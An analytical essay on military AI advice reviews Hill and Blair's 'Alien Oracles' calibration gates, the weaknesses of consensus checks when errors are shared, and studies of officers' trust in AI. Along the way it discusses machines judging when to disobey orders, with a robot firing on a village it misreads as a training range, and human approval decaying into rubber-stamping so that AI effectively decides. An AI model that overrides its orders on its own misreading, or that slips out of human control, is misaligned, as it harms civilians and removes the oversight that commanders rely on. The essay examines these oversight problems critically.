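Negotiators have made little progress. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain uses that phrase alongside "appropriate human oversight", while NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A technological lead also does not guarantee victory. Hegseth named the project to build the new command after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

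The most serious objection is to letting machines judge when to disobey. Hill and Thompson answer that good commanders welcome disciplined initiative, and that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They are right that a robot obeying every order would be dangerous too, but a subordinate can safely depart from orders only after understanding the situation correctly.

Suppose a robot's orders describe a village as an empty training range, but its sensors pick up cooking fires and voices. If the robot gave its orders too much weight, it might classify these as part of the exercise and open fire. *Systems of Denial* describes naval officers making much the same mistake when they explained away reports of faulty torpedoes.

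The disciplined initiative test would deliberately put robots in this kind of situation, out of contact with anyone who could correct them. Making a robot more likely to question its orders is not an obvious fix, because it might then abandon a lawful, sensible order because of its own mistake.

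## How does Hill think commanders should use AI advice they cannot understand?

Hill thinks commanders should rely on AI advice they cannot understand if several independently developed AI systems agree on it, and should investigate if the systems disagree. He proposed this in "Alien Oracles", a September 2025 essay in War on the Rocks written with Dustin Blair, an army officer and War College graduate. Blair was then chief of fires at US Army Cyber Command ("fires" is the military's word for attacks on targets, traditionally with artillery). Hill and Blair worry that a commander could become the agent who carries out a machine's plan, whereas people usually worry that machines will carry out human orders badly.

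### Why Hill lost faith in human approval

Hill and Gerras had laid the basis for this argument in a three-part series in September 2024. The first part, War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, argues against the belief that intuition will always give people an edge over AI. Hill and Gerras accept that some experts, such as experienced firefighters, can judge a situation quickly and well. But the psychologist Paul Meehl found that even crude statistical methods matched or beat the predictions of clinical psychologists. War also seldom meets any of the conditions that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman considered necessary for trusting expert intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice in it, and quick, clear feedback.

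In the second part, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that human approval will fail even if human judgment is good. The title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them, so she hides them in her hat. Hill and Gerras expect that officers who must approve every action in a fast war will also fall behind, and will cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting whatever the AI proposes, or changing its settings without permission. The AI would then be making the decisions, even though a human would officially still be in the loop.

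Their real-world example is an Israeli intelligence officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender proposed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

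In the last part, *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) extend Hill's 2016 case for autonomous weapons to "empowered military AI", which would make lethal and other high-stakes decisions on its own. They accept that the skeptics may be right, but think finding out would take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions.

"Alien Oracles" is more cautious. It leaves a commander in charge and looks for a way to filter the advice that reaches them.

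### Vicksburg and the three premises

In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant was stuck outside Vicksburg, a Confederate city on the Mississippi. He decided to leave his supply lines behind, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his generals, thought this was reckless and predicted defeat, but he followed orders and the plan worked. Hill and Blair expect AI to put future commanders in Sherman's position, by recommending plans that seem reckless to them but may work.

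The analogy is weaker than it looks. Sherman understood the plan but thought it was a bad one. Hill and Blair say he went along with it because he knew and trusted Grant. A commander using a new AI might neither understand its advice nor have any experience with the system.

Hill and Blair's first premise is that advanced AI will have better strategic judgment than people, at least in some complex domains. It can find patterns that no person would notice in millions of war games, and it can learn by playing against itself instead of copying human habits. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaStar mastered StarCraft II, a video game about running an economy and an army, with strategies that top players found "unimaginably unusual".

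But unlike war, these games have fixed rules and a known winner, and a learning program can play them an enormous number of times. A military AI could practice in simulations, but it would then learn to beat the simulation, including whatever the designers got wrong about the enemy.

Hill's 2024 argument also weakens this premise. If war is too irregular, and its feedback too slow, to train a human expert, it is poor training for a machine too. Hill and Gerras point out that an AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them, while an officer may not, but this doesn't give the AI more wars to learn from. AI has improved enormously since AlphaStar and may well become a better strategist than any general, but victories in games are not good evidence that it will.

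Their second premise is that the more creative the advice, the harder it will be to understand. The main example is move 37 in a game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. But bad moves are baffling too, and AlphaGo played some very strange ones in the fourth game of that match, a game it lost. Some creative ideas, such as Grant's, are also easy to understand once somebody has had them.

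The third premise is that an AI system can't fully explain its best ideas to a commander in real time. Explainable AI methods are meant to show people why a system gave a particular output. Hill and Blair worry that an explanation can be plausible and comforting without describing what the system did, like telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Checking the explanation also takes time, and they cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic.

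Research on how people use AI advice gives Hill's view some support. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI.

Still, a commander may not need a full explanation, because checking a plan is a different job from finding one. Sherman didn't need to know how Grant had thought of the march. It was more useful to know what the march depended on, such as whether the army could feed itself in enemy country. An AI system could list its plan's assumptions, and staff officers could check many of them without tracing its computations. Hill and Blair don't discuss this option. It would be too slow for shooting down missiles, but their essay is about operational and strategic decisions, and a campaign like Vicksburg takes weeks.

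### Two gates from the artillery

Hill and Blair want commanders to have justified trust in AI, which rests on evidence of a system's performance instead of an explanation of its advice. To establish that trust, they propose two automatic checks, which they call calibration gates and borrow from field artillery.

Calibration by consensus comes from the rule that gunners must verify their firing data independently. The mission goes ahead only if the separate calculations match within a set tolerance. In the AI version, several systems work on the same problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If they reach similar answers, their recommendation goes to the commander.

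Calibration by disagreement comes from how gunners adjust their aim. They expect the first rounds to miss, observe where the shells land, correct the error and repeat until they are confident enough to fire in earnest. When AI systems disagree, Hill and Blair want people to treat this as a sign of hidden bias, bad data or erratic behavior, and to find the cause before anyone acts.

Both gates would run at machine speed, and a person would step in only when the systems diverged. Hill and Blair think that without the gates, human supervisors would either slow the AI to human speed or rubber-stamp its output. In a War Room podcast about the 2024 series, one of the speakers had warned, "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

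The consensus gate is the better of the two borrowings, but it needs a definition of agreement. Firing data are numbers, so an army can decide how much two results may differ and still count as agreeing. Two AI systems might both recommend crossing a river but choose crossings forty miles apart, and Hill and Blair don't say whether that counts as agreement.

A deeper problem with the disagreement gate is that disagreement between AI systems only shows how far their answers are from each other. All of the answers could be far from correct. An artillery observer can measure how far a shell landed from the target, and the gunners can then correct their aim. A commander can't use trial invasions to correct a plan in the same way.

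### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose three AI systems each choose between a right plan and a wrong one, and each chooses the wrong one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and all three are right 72.9 percent of the time. So they agree in 73 percent of cases, and only one in 730 of their unanimous recommendations is wrong.

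Now suppose that a shared flaw causes all three systems to err in 5 percent of cases, and that their other errors are independent. Each system still errs 10 percent of the time, but all three err together in about 5 percent of cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong together | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All three agree | 73% | 86% |
| Unanimous recommendations that are wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 17 |
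| Cases sent to a person, per 1,000 | 270 | 142 |

The gate still helps a little, since a single system would be wrong one time in ten. But the shared flaw makes the gate about forty times less reliable. It also makes the gate seem to work better, because the systems agree more often and need human attention less often. Adding more systems doesn't fix this, because ten systems with the same flaw would still all be wrong in 5 percent of cases.

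It is hard to get AI systems to make independent errors, because different companies train their models on much of the same text and an army would probably give every system the same intelligence reports. An enemy's dummy tanks could fool every system that relies on the same satellite photographs.

An exercise at the War College shows how easily a gap in the inputs could spread. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a session on July 1, 2025, in which army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They used Donovan, a military system from Scale AI running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. It wasn't in the scenario or the students' papers, so two more systems given the same papers might well have left it out too, and the gate would then have passed the advice.

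Requiring all three AI systems to agree could also block the sort of plan that Hill and Blair hope to get from AI. Grant, Sherman and a third orthodox general would not have agreed on the march to Vicksburg if they had been the three systems. If each system independently had a one-in-five chance of finding a brilliant plan, at least one would find it about half the time, but all three would find it less than 1 percent of the time.

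Hill and Blair could reply that the disagreement gate sends the odd plan to a person for scrutiny rather than throwing it away. But by their own second premise, that person is unlikely to understand it. Having the other systems try to defeat the plan might work better than checking whether they had thought of it themselves. Hill and Blair say recommendations should survive "adversarial scrutiny", so this would be a fairly natural extension of their idea.

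If the errors were independent, 270 of every 1,000 recommendations would go to a person, who in a fast enough war would again be unable to keep up.

### Do officers trust AI advice?

The evidence on how officers treat AI advice is recent and doesn't test the gates directly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. In October 2023, officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war. They rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

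Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties had the largest effect. The highest casualty level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a system that caused at most two casualties. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

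So these officers cared a lot about results, as Hill and Blair would expect, but they also wanted people involved. The experiment did not vary whether officers could understand the AI or whether other systems agreed with it. Lushenko presents the study as being about strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology that army forces use in battle, for purposes such as strikes and intelligence collection, rather than advice on how to win a campaign.

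Kahn and colleagues measured behavior instead of opinions. In May 2025 they had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from wing and tail shape, with up to ten seconds for each. The cadets then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

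In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, cadets in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, though some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting correct advice can be deadly, as it was in 1988, when the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down.

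One result supports Hill and Blair. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that it was still being tested. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a machine or a person. The cadets gave more weight to a well-tested system even though nobody had explained to them how the AI worked. But they were future lieutenants looking at pictures of aircraft, which they could check against a guide, while a general has no such guide for checking a baffling campaign plan.

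A small episode from the War College suggests the opposite. On July 18, 2025, a team in a Pacific war game asked Donovan for a plan early on. Half an hour into the game, the players realized that the plan, which had looked fine, ignored resource limits. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of this.

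### The replies

Wilcox and Metcalf, who both teach at the War College, have written the clearest direct reply to "Alien Oracles". They cite it for the idea that commanders will become agents of AI systems, and say that such arguments wrongly assume large language models are fit for operational and strategic planning. They note that in earlier experiments at the college, these models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember long exchanges.

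This complaint does not fully apply to Hill and Blair, since their examples are game-playing programs and they never mention language models. It still matters in practice because the army has been trying out language models with its planning staffs.

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that command requires abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for something without precedent, and that generative AI can't do this because of how it is designed. Their evidence is too thin to support the claim about AI. They admit it is anecdotal, and it comes from two exercises with a 2024 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. The students also missed Taiwan, so missing it doesn't show an inability to reason abductively.

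Hill and Blair are more convincing about responsibility. They want staff officers to "own" a plan, because a person will have to brief it and live with the consequences. They don't address a practical problem, which is that a commander who never understood why a plan should work will struggle to notice that it is failing, or to change it if the enemy jams the link to the AI. Sherman disliked Grant's plan but understood it well enough to help carry it out.

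C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the college's Strategic Research and Assessment Department, approaches the problem differently and does not mention Hill. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which don't. Identifying a tank is a puzzle, so an army can measure how reliably an AI does it. Predicting what an enemy intends is a mystery, and the outcome may not show whether the AI's advice was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff also warns that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

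If Pfaff is right, the error calculation above overstates how well the gates work, because it assumes that one of the two plans is correct. Pfaff would have commanders judge how well the whole team of people and machines perceives its surroundings, explains them and adapts over repeated decisions. That seems sensible for a long campaign, but it is less useful to a commander facing a single urgent decision, who could at least use a consensus gate.

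In a 2026 project, three faculty panels at the college also questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok directly, examining them on its capstone, which measures senior officers' strategic thinking. Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) reports that the findings favor dialogue-based testing in specific fields as a more rigorous standard. In a dialogue, an examiner can ask what a plan assumes and what would make it fail, but the gates have no step for either question.

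There is no clear public sign that Hill has answered these critics, or that any military has built the gates. Blair's command was still keeping people in charge in the summer of 2026. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, described daily meetings to decide which risks an AI agent might handle and which need a person. For now, he said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, "humans are all responsible for risk".
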